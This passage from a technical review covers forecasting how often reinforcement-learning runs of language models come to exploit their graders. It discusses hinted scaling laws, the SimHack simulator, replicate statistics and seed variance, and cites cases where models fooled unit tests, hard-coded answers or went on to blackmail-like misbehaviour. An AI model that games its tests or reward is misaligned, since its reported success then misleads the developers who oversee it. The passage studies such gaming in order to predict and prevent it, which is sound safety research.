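where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, $F$ is a floor for models that are only guessing, and $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve.

The forecast depends on the assumption that help and compute add inside the brackets, so a given amount of help is worth the same increase in compute for every model. The small models all score at the minimum without hints, which gives no information about $\beta_1$, the effect of compute. Hints raise their scores above the minimum, and we can then estimate $\beta_1$ from the differences between models. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

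The main test used Delphi, a series of language models with 0.4 to 25 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model used 10²³ operations of training compute and solved 25.9% of the problems. With logit mixing, a hinted law fitted only to models with at most a thousandth of that compute predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores predicted a score 13 points too low, and its prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the largest model's compute.

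Unhinted fits can also forecast too high. An unhinted curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models forecast that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 percentage points. Results from the two small models barely constrained the unhinted curve's slope, much as counts of 0, 0 and 3 barely constrained the slope of the log-odds line.

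Repeated seeds reduced forecast error even here. The researchers trained extra Delphi models so that every size except the largest had three seeds. The logit-mixing forecasts then had an average error of 3.3 points across nine choices of training models, compared with 10.2 points with one seed per size.

Delphi models below 10²² operations solved at most 12% of the problems even after seeing the full worked solution, so written hints helped them little. Each kind of written hint alone gave forecasts that were substantially too low or too high, and the researchers averaged the two. Logit mixing worked better but needs a suitable teacher. Some teachers kept referring to the hint in their answers, and the forecasts based on them were poor.

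### Hints about an exploit

van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could also help developers control reward hacking, but they didn't test this. A developer could show models of several sizes part of an exploit, measure how often they complete it, and forecast how often the target would produce it unaided.

The closest existing experiment is the importance-sampling test in EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, which started a model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit. Longer openings generally had a greater effect. At the first checkpoint, openings from a fine-tuned copy of the model produced an exploit 4.1% of the time at 5 words, 13.1% at 45 words and 18.6% at 100 words. Openings written by Claude had almost no effect, with exploit rates of 0.5% at 5 words and 0.9% at 100. An opening's effect therefore depends on who wrote it as well as on its length. The experiment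 used one model size, so it can't show whether an opening affects a large model as much as a small one.

Hints also cover only the routes their author thought of. EleutherAI's openings missed the accidental early exploits for this reason, but they did better on four kinds of exploit that appeared late and mostly needed more complicated code. At checkpoint 25, the estimated rate for these was 0.08% and the measured rate was 0.10%, although the estimate at the next checkpoint was five times too low. Hinting may therefore suit exploits that a model has to plan, provided the developer already knows about them.

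Accuracy is a harder problem. An error of 3 percentage points is small for a mathematics test, but exploits that occur at far lower rates can matter in a large run. A law with a floor of a few per cent cannot distinguish between rates below that floor. A law for exploits would have to fit the logarithm of the rate, so it would depend on the rare events that are hardest to measure.

A hint may also remove the difference the developer wants to measure. In EleutherAI's earlier test, for example, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to hack but not equally inclined to, and a test with hints could miss that difference.

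Even a perfect estimate of propensity would leave out other influences on training, such as how often the target solves the task honestly. To include them, a developer could apply the hint to the whole training run. Lyu and colleagues similarly fine-tuned a policy on small doses of degenerate answers. The developer could repeat this at several model sizes and doses, measure the share of runs with an exploit for each combination, and fit a joint curve to predict the share for a large model with no dose.

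That curve would again assume that the effects of dose and size simply add. *Countdown-Code* gives reason to doubt this, because it found that larger models hacked less than smaller ones without a dose and more with one. If a dose can reverse the effect of size, a single slope can't extend results from dosed models to an undosed one. Checking for such a reversal with four sizes, five doses and 20 seeds for each combination would take 400 runs.

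## Forecasting larger runs from smaller ones

The curves in the previous section extend trends from small models, but no published study appears to have tested whether such a curve predicts how often exploits take over larger runs. The closest test is *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026), which used runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to forecast when exploits would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model, and checked the forecasts against 80 real runs.

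### Simulating behaviour instead of weights

The main experiments use 992 LeetCode problems and the `run_tests()` loophole from *Steering RL Training*. A detector labels every rollout as correct, hacking or other. The hacking label covers even failed attempts to fool the tests and correct solutions that come with weakened tests. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are labeled hacking.

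SimHack doesn't model the network's weights. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities of the three labels. The researchers estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the target model before training. If those are $p_C$, $p_H$ and $p_O$ for correct, hacking and other, the simulator stores $z_C=\log(p_C/p_O)$ and $z_H=\log(p_H/p_O)$. Training adds an offset $\delta$ to each, and the probability of hacking becomes

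$$P(\text{hacking})=\frac{e^{z_H+\delta_H}}{1+e^{z_C+\delta_C}+e^{z_H+\delta_H}}.$$

Suppose that before training, 1% of the model's responses to some problem are hacks, 19% are correct and 80% are neither. If training raises $\delta_H$ to 4.4 and leaves $\delta_C$ at zero, the share of hacks rises to about 45%.

At each simulated step, the recipe determines which problems come up and how many rollouts each one gets. The simulator draws labels at random from the current probabilities and gives each rollout an advantage, as GRPO would. It then updates the offsets of every problem, including those outside the batch:

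$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\rho_t\,(A_t\odot\delta_t+b_t).$$

The term $b_t$ is a new push towards or away from each behaviour, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the offsets already built up. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\rho_t$ follows the learning rate. The full version also smooths the updates over time.

Both $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on what the batch contained, because a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. With 992 problems and two behaviours, a full table of these effects would have nearly 4 million entries, far too many to estimate from a few runs. The researchers give each pair of problem and behaviour a short "sender" vector and a short "receiver" vector. The effect of one pair on another is the product of the first pair's sender vector and the second's receiver vector. They fit this low-rank model by choosing the vectors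 that make the behaviour in the small runs most probable.

Repeating the simulation with new random draws gives a distribution of onset times. If 30 of 100 simulated runs reach onset before step 150, the forecast is a 30% chance of onset before that step.

### Eight recipes on the larger model

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B under one recipe. They then forecast runs of Qwen3-4B under eight recipes that differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Each recipe had ten real runs and 100 simulated ones.

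For comparison, they also made forecasts from real runs of the target recipe. They split its ten runs at random into two groups of five, used one group to predict the other, and repeated this 100 times. They scored SimHack on the same held-out groups.

| Target recipe | Error in median onset: SimHack | Five real runs | Early-onset loss: SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
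| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Random order 2 (as in the small runs) | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 0.149 | 0.276 |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 |
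| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Average without the first row | 12.9% | 26.9% | 0.090 | 0.095 |

SimHack's forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for forecasts from five real runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between forecast and observed onsets, compared with 0.67 for the forecasts from real runs.

The zeros in the first row almost certainly mean that exploits never took over under that recipe. When a run doesn't reach an onset, the researchers record its final step as the onset. If all ten runs stayed below 50%, every group of five would have the same recorded onset, and a simulator that also predicted no onset would score zero. The researchers don't comment on this row. SimHack correctly forecast that exploits wouldn't take over within the run, but this result can't show how precisely it predicts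 timing.

Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. If both methods ranked the recipe last, removing it would also lower the rank correlations to about 0.78 and 0.50.

Five real runs are a weaker standard than they seem, because each comparison sets one group of five against another and chance affects both. If both groups contribute equally to the error, a forecaster who knew every recipe's true median would still miss the held-out groups by about $26.9\%/\sqrt2$, or 19%. SimHack's error is lower still, at 12.9%, presumably through luck. Most of that error could therefore come from noise in the held-out runs, and ten runs per recipe are too few to measure the simulator's own error.

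The early-onset columns matter more to someone who can train only once. They give scores for forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. A forecast that is too late is penalized by 0.8 times its relative error, and one that is too early by 0.2 times. On this measure, SimHack is on average barely better than five real runs, and it does worse on three of the eight recipes.

The ten small runs took about 133 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. One run of the larger model took about 49 hours, so five runs for each of eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. However, SimHack also needs the larger model's starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling 1,024 attempts at each of the 992 problems. This produced about a million rollouts, roughly the number produced by 20 average runs of the larger model with the default batch size. *SimHack* doesn't report how much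 compute this step used. Sampling takes less compute than training, and the same samples can be used for every recipe that starts from the same model, so the method saves the most compute when a developer wants to compare many recipes.

### What came from the small model

SimHack takes its starting probabilities from the larger model, so it doesn't predict how size changes a model's propensity to exploit or its ability to solve problems honestly. These two factors seemed to explain much of the disagreement between the size ladders. A developer can measure both before reinforcement learning starts, so this is no obstacle in practice. The small model supplied only the dynamics, meaning how strongly a reward changes behaviour and how far that change spreads to other problems.

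Random order 2 is the cleanest test of whether these dynamics carry over, since its recipe differs from the small runs only in model size. The forecast of median onset was off by 13.8%. The early-onset loss was the worst in the table, and means the forecast was either about 20% too late or 78% too early. The error in the median makes a late forecast more likely. The small model's dynamics may therefore predict a typical run fairly well but miss how early exploits can take over in an unlucky one.

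Several features of the experiment made the transfer easier than it would be for a frontier run. The larger model has less than seven times as many parameters as the smaller one and comes from the same family. Both models trained with LoRA at the same rank, so the result may not hold when training updates all the weights. The researchers also knew the loophole in advance and had a detector for it. They tested a second loophole, in which models hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt, but used only one recipe and five runs of each model.

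The need for shared problems is a stricter requirement, because SimHack learns separate vectors for each problem and can't simulate a run on problems the small model never attempted. The small model also has to sometimes solve each problem. Otherwise, its runs contain no evidence about what happens when the larger model's correct solutions earn rewards. The same applies to exploits too difficult for the small model. Frontier developers train on tasks that a model a hundredth of the size might always fail, which would leave part of the simulator without data.

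A rare exploit may not appear in any of the 1,024 attempts. When that happens, the researchers replace the estimated rate of zero with a small positive number, and the forecast can depend on the number they choose.

### Choosing between recipes

The researchers also used SimHack to choose between recipes. They evaluated problem orders they had designed by hand to delay hacking, and picked four for real training runs. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and honest accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79.

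This is good evidence that small runs can guide a choice, because the researchers selected the orders before training on them. It doesn't show how much of the delay came from the simulator, because all the hand-made designs aimed to delay hacking and the researchers didn't report training the rejected ones.

SimHack's accuracy also needs to be compared with that of a much simpler method, running every recipe on the small model and assuming the larger one will have the same onset. *SimHack* doesn't report this comparison, although 205 of the 325 runs in its dataset are of the smaller model.

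Prime Intellect's "silver" experiment is a small example of how the simple method can fail. The secret word took over at step 64 in a 1-billion-parameter model and step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter one. When the prompt told the models not to write about metals, it took over sooner, at steps 41 and 53. When the prompt gave them permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, it took over at step 51 in the smaller model but not within 100 steps in the larger. The smaller model's onset was therefore a nearly exact forecast for the first prompt but badly wrong for the third, and it wrongly placed the third prompt's onset before the first's. Some of this could be due to the random seed, since Prime Intellect doesn't report repeat runs.

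Fitting several recipes together doesn't guarantee transfer either. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies when models learn a new action in a simple game. It fits one curve to thirteen recipes, using the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt succeeds with that action. The curve predicted left-out recipes that lay between the fitted ones, but not recipes with lower learning rates or new model sizes. SimHack did better across sizes, but it was tested at a lower learning rate only on the recipe whose runs apparently never reached onset.

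### Forecasts of ordinary performance

Researchers have done more work on forecasting how well models perform their tasks after reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem. They fit the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves, $R$, as an S-shaped function of training compute, $C$:

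$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, while a power law fitted to almost the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

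These forecasts extend a run from its own beginning, so they don't show that results from a small model can predict those of a large one. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws across model sizes to future work. The forecasts also depend on a stable training recipe, and their initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Some methods that led early on did worse with more compute, so even a ranking of recipes can reverse in longer runs.

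Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did forecast across sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, with three runs of each configuration, and modelled the share of problems the model fails, $L$, as

$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The slope $k$ measures how quickly a model learns, and it levels off as models grow. A fit to base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters gives a slope of about 0.12 at 72 billion, which means that doubling the compute cuts the failure share by about 8%. This closely matched the 72-billion-parameter model's actual learning curve.

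Tan and colleagues give a formula for how the slope changes with size but none for $E(N)$, which sets the height of the curve. As in SimHack's forecast, the small models mainly supply the rate of change. The forecast also extends only from 32 to 72 billion parameters, a little more than a twofold increase.

Pretraining measurements can help forecast how a model will perform after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss strongly predicts a model's score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, but predicts its score before reinforcement learning less well.

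Forecasts become less reliable outside the tasks used for training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports curves fitted to the first 200 steps of two runs. The runs then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Forecasts for mathematics stayed accurate, while those for coding and planning were more erratic. An S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute often fitted the first 200 steps equally well, then diverged.

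How well results extrapolate also depends on the measure used. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games. The average game score didn't extrapolate well to more compute. Elo, a rating used in chess, worked better, following a trend that held for up to 100 times as much compute. The researchers calculated it by comparing the scores of pairs of agents on the same levels. But Elo depends only on which agent scored higher, so an agent that wins through an exploit gets the same credit as one that plays as intended.

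### How much the start of a run reveals

A developer who can't predict a run before it starts might still be able to predict the rest of it from its beginning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with TEA LEAVES, a benchmark of 682 real training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and some of the code, and predicts the rest of the curve. Forecasts are scored for skill, where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect.

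On pretraining loss, Claude Opus 5 reached a skill of 0.70, and the best curve-fitting method reached 0.66. On reinforcement-learning runs, whose reward curves are much noisier, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 and the curve-fitting method reached 0.13. A skill of 0.43 means that the forecast error was still 57% of the error from repeating the last observed value. Reward is therefore hard to forecast across varied runs, even when the forecaster has seen a fifth of the target run.

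One forecasting method, trained on past pretraining runs, had a skill score of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the target run's sweep, a set of related experiments that vary a few settings. The score fell to 0.28 when the researchers removed that sweep from the training data. A forecaster can therefore look accurate because it was trained on runs very similar to the target. SimHack's small runs share their problems, loophole and model family with its targets, so its accuracy on a new environment could also be much lower.

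The benchmark also tests whether forecasters can recognise runs that are about to fail. The best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one 73% of the time when the failure was 2% of the training budget away, and 61–67% of the time when it was 10% away, where chance is 50%. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the only monitor that caught at least half of the failures was a threshold on a quantity they had used to label many of those failures. An exploit could be harder to spot than these failures, because a run that learns one can have an excellent reward curve.

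### Why a reward forecast doesn't reveal exploits

If a grader gives every accepted answer the same reward, a forecast of the average reward predicts only the combined rate of honest solutions and exploits. A model that solves 85% of its problems honestly and exploits the grader on 5% gets the same average reward as one that solves 5% honestly and exploits the grader on 85%. Scoring the models on new problems doesn't distinguish them if the exploit works on those too. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that on two reasoning tasks with loopholes, training accuracy rose sharply while accuracy on a clean test stagnated or fluctuated.

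Models can earn nearly the same reward with different mixes of strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) used three different mixtures of problems to train models that could reason in two legitimate ways. Accuracy ended near 100% with all three mixtures, but the share of each way of reasoning followed the mixture. Nobody could have told from the final accuracy alone which way a model mostly used.

The theory in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* helps explain why. Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and study training in which a very weak penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. They prove that on a training problem, reinforcement learning removes the strategies that earn nothing and keeps the others in their starting proportions. Suppose that a model starts with an honest strategy 6% of the time and an exploit 2% of the time, and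 that both always earn the reward. Training ends with 75% honest answers and 25% exploits, and the reward reaches 100%. Without any penalty, the theory implies that the model ends up using only the strategy that was more common at the start, here the honest one, and the reward still reaches 100%.

The theory predicts that on new problems, a model will favour the strategies that earned rewards on the most training problems, with similar problems counting more. If one exploit works on every problem while each honest method solves only some, the model could favour the exploit on new problems even if it used it less often at first. The proof shows that the reward doesn't determine the mix of strategies, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies and a much simplified network, so it can't predict the mix in a real model.

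The onset of an exploit is also hard to forecast because it can depend on a few early samples, whereas reward averages over thousands of problems, most of which improve gradually. The reward ceiling fitted by Khatri and colleagues varied by at most 1.5 percentage points across three runs. In the *SimHack* experiments, the median onsets of two groups of five runs under the same recipe differed by an average of 27% across recipes, even excluding the recipe that apparently never reached onset.

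A developer with a good gold reward could fit separate curves to the proxy and gold rewards and forecast the gap between them. But before an exploit spreads, the gap reflects only ordinary grading errors, so the early part of the run gives little information about when the gap will widen. The forecast gap would also be too uncertain to reveal an exploit in 1% of rollouts if each reward forecast were accurate to within 2 percentage points, as Khatri and colleagues suggest for their ceiling.

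Forecasting the policy's behaviour is more promising than forecasting its score. *PoEM* (2026) previews what a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards, without further training. A developer could search the preview's outputs for exploits, but the paper doesn't test whether the method predicts unintended effects such as rare failures. SimHack forecasts exploits separately from correct solutions, but it needs a detector for the exploit and small runs from which to learn how that exploit spreads.

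## Repeating a large run a few times

Repeating the target run avoids the assumptions needed to extrapolate from small models, but few developers can pay for more than a few repeats. Khatri and colleagues, for example, repeated their recipe in three runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours each, but did their 100,000 GPU-hour run only once.

The table shows how little two to five replicates establish by themselves. The third column applies to scores that follow a bell curve.

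| Replicates | 95% upper bound on the exploit-run share if all are clean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one | Smallest possible two-sided p-value between two recipes with this many runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 0.45 to 32 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.57 to 3.7 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.008 |

A developer learns most from a few replicates when their outcomes differ, because the outcome must then depend on the seed. If half of all runs end in an exploit, two replicates have a 50% chance of including both outcomes, and five have a 94% chance. If a tenth of runs end in one, five replicates have only a 41% chance.

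### Adding replicates to a forecast

Replicates are worth more in combination with a forecast from small models. A convenient way to write the forecast is as a Beta distribution for the exploit-run share $\theta$, with density proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

The mean of the Beta forecast is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each replicate that ends in an exploit adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each clean one adds 1 to $\beta$. The forecast therefore has the same weight as $\alpha+\beta$ replicates.

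Suppose small models suggest an exploit-run share of 75%, and the developer treats this evidence as worth four replicates. The forecast is then Beta(3,1). Two clean replicates change it to Beta(3,3), which lowers the mean to 50%. The 95% upper limit falls less, from 98% to 81%. A third clean run gives Beta(3,4), with a mean of 43% and an upper limit of 73%. Three clean runs alone would give a limit of 63%, but the forecast also includes the small-model evidence of exploits.

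The answer depends heavily on the weight. The next table starts from the same 75% each time.

| Weight of the small-model forecast | Starting distribution | Mean after two clean replicates | Mean after two exploit runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 replicate | Beta(0.75, 0.25) | 25% | 92% |
| 4 replicates | Beta(3, 1) | 50% | 83% |
| 20 replicates | Beta(15, 5) | 68% | 77% |
| 100 replicates | Beta(75, 25) | 74% | 75% |

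Two replicates can't show which weight was right. The probability that both runs are clean is 16% under the forecast with the lightest weight and 6% under the one with the heaviest, so two clean runs favour the lightest by less than three to one.

Each small run should count as only a fraction of a replicate of the large run. Jiang and colleagues observed hacking in seven of ten runs of a 4-billion-parameter model without a penalty. If each of those runs counts as a full replicate, updating a flat Beta(1,1) prior gives Beta(8,4), and two large-model runs without hacking would lower the mean probability of hacking only from 67% to 57%. If each counts as a fifth of a replicate, the same two large-model runs would lower the mean from 60% to 40%.

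Replicates also give the developer a choice of which model to release. Under Beta(3,1), the probability that at least one of three runs ends without exploits is 50%. But a developer who picks the run with the fewest detected exploits will tend to favour runs whose exploits the detector misses.

### Estimating the weight from the gaps between sizes

A hierarchical model replaces a guessed weight with an estimated one. It assumes that each model size follows a common trend but also deviates from it by a random amount:

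$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}=a+bz_j+u_j,\qquad u_j\sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

Here $z_j$ is the size on a logarithmic scale, and $\tau$ is how far a single size typically falls from the line, apart from seed noise. If the sizes scatter widely around the line, $\tau$ is large and the small models should get little weight.

The earlier worked forecast for a 1-trillion-parameter model used 20 runs at each of three small sizes. Assuming no scatter, the variance of its log-odds was 1.95. Scatter adds $9.25\,\tau^2$, of which $8.25\,\tau^2$ comes from the three small sizes, whose deviations grow as the line extends to the target, and $\tau^2$ comes from the target's own deviation. The table converts each result into the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance.

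| Scatter between sizes, $\tau$ | Forecast | Weight in replicates | Forecast after two clean replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 4.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 1.9 | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.8 | 22% |

So 60 small runs are worth about four replicates of the target at best, and less than one if the sizes scatter widely.

Three sizes are too few to estimate $\tau$, even when the points lie close to a straight line. Seed noise alone moves each point by about half a unit, so even the nearly straight line in the worked forecast is only 2.3 times as likely with $\tau=0$ as with $\tau=1$. Measuring more sizes would help. A developer with size ladders for a dozen other exploits could also estimate a single $\tau$ from all of them, assuming this exploit is no more erratic than the others.

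### Seed variation in a 70-billion-parameter model

Few studies repeat reinforcement learning on a large model that can exploit its grader. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) did so with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so that generally only exploits earned reward. The prompt hinted at the exploits. Some runs reached a hack rate of about 100%, while others never learned to hack. Outcomes can therefore still differ between seeds at this size, although training lasted only 24 steps and some of the runs that didn't hack may have needed more time to learn.

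When the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, nearly every run hacked within 10 to 15 steps. The reinforcement learning was the same, so the earlier training had raised the share of runs that hacked.

The study mainly tested whether the documents would stop hacking from leading to other misbehaviour, such as blackmail, and found that they didn't. The four hacking runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, and the five without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, this one gives the largest difference, so an exact permutation test gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible for groups of this size. Testing each model on more prompts wouldn't lower this minimum, because the test uses a single score for each run. A developer who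 compared 20 recipes and divided the usual 5% threshold by 20 could never reach significance with five runs of each.

### When the seed matters more than the recipe

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to reason in Greek. They compared several datasets and training schedules, then repeated one recipe with three seeds. Each seed set the order of the data and the initial LoRA weights.

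| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than any difference they had measured between recipes, so they abandoned five conclusions. They calculated that confirming their largest difference, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and confirming a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. These seed counts are rough because the measured standard deviation, 4.4 points, has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

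Two of the runs are almost identical and one is much worse, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary noise. If so, a standard deviation is a poor summary, and the developer needs to know how often the failure occurs. One failure in three runs is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 6% to 79%.

The language of the reasoning didn't change between seeds, but that measure was already at its maximum and could hardly vary. The length of the reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos also describe as stable, though it varied slightly more in proportion than accuracy did. Length was still a useful measure because fine-tuning had cut it from about 1,010 words to about 150, a change far larger than the variation between seeds. Similarly, a few replicates could easily confirm that an exploit had risen from almost no rollouts to most of them, but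 not that its rate had changed by a few percentage points.

Response length isn't always stable either. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had a mean response length of 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, while the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.5 points. A measure that varies little between seeds under one recipe may therefore vary more under another.

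Developers who train many large models under different recipes could study one feature of a recipe by pooling those models, which would cost less than repeating each recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos made this kind of comparison across 15 separately trained models and found a 6.9-point difference in accuracy associated with a second phase of training (p = 0.0008). It was the only accuracy effect they still trusted.

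### Seeds that have no effect

Replicates help only if they differ. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods for training language models after pretraining, and found that changing the seed usually changed nothing. The training code never passed the intended seed to the software component that shuffles the data, so that component used its default seed of 0. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored exactly 51.18% on school mathematics problems with all three seeds.

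With a bug like this, three clean runs would provide no more information than one. Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable because the sampling of rollouts usually still varies. Li's reinforcement-learning runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6%. But every run could use the same problem order without anyone noticing, so it is worth checking that the first batches differ.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. The standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.22 to 1.78 points, and DPO's was 0.61. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%, with a reported standard deviation of 2.01 points. Li suggests that training may become less stable as models get larger.

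The numbers don't support this. The sample standard deviation of those two scores is 2.84, not 2.01, and with only two runs its 95% confidence interval extends from 1.3 to 91 points. Five other DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.27, almost four times that of the three repaired runs. The apparent effect of size is no larger than the difference between two measurements at the same size.

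The rankings of the methods changed much more. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, was 15.7 points behind supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and 9.4 points ahead at 7 billion. These gaps are far larger than the seed noise at the smaller size, although Li did not rerun the 7-billion-parameter models after the fix. Much of SimPO's lead came from formatting, since it shrank to about 0.6 points when the grader accepted answers in any format. Still, a few large runs would have been enough to overturn the small-model ranking only if the developer had given that ranking little weight.

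### Instability that appears only in larger models

A developer needs more replicates if large runs vary more than small ones. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), sets of three GRPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.46 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.44 at 7 billion. With only three seeds, each true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so the close match is partly luck. The runs trained models on ordinary mathematics, and their stability may not extend to runs where the model can find an exploit.

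Larger models may not train stably even when smaller ones do. In *PolyPythias* (2025), the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Training was mostly consistent, and measures of what the models had learned about language followed very similar paths at every size. But two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, while none of the 40 smaller ones did.

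If all sizes had the same risk, both failures would fall in the largest group about 4% of the time, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that size affects risk. If the true failure rate at the largest size was 20%, three replicates would have had only a 49% chance of including a failure, and five would have had a 67% chance.

The researchers could identify the failing runs with a statistical model of how weights change during training, even when they had fitted it only to smaller networks. However, a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. By then a developer has already paid for most of the run, so the small models gave little early warning of the failure.

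### Cheaper substitutes for a full repeat

Developers can reduce the cost by repeating only part of the training. Each substitute leaves out some of the randomness in a full repeat.

| Substitute | What varies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat only reinforcement learning from a shared checkpoint | Rollouts and the order of problems | Variation from pretraining |
| Branch late in a run | Random choices after the branch | Early luck, including when the first exploits earn rewards |
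| Reinitialise the top layers and retrain | The new weights, and any later randomness | Variation in how the lower layers developed |

Repeating only the reinforcement learning stage can take far less compute than repeating the whole training run. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Five repeats would have used less than a fifth of the compute needed to pretrain the model again. The saving is shrinking as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

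Repeats from the same checkpoint can miss most of the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models from seven pretraining seeds many times each and attributed 89.9% of the variance in the results to the pretraining seed. If outcomes from one checkpoint had a correlation of 0.9, five repeats from it would be equivalent to only 1.09 independent runs of the whole pipeline. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation of its own three seeds, which shared a starting checkpoint.

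A developer also couldn't spot a lucky checkpoint from its loss. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* compared 266 pretraining runs with nearly the same loss and found that their results after fine-tuning still varied. It also took ten seeds and paired their initial weights with one another's data orders. A seed's original score didn't predict how well either its weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

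Once pretraining has finished, the developer knows which checkpoint the target run will start from, and can repeat the run from there to estimate how often it leads to reward exploits. If the developer makes the forecast before pretraining, or for the next model in a series, the target run will start from a different checkpoint. Repeats from one existing checkpoint could then make the forecast look far more certain than it is, because they don't show how much the results vary between checkpoints.

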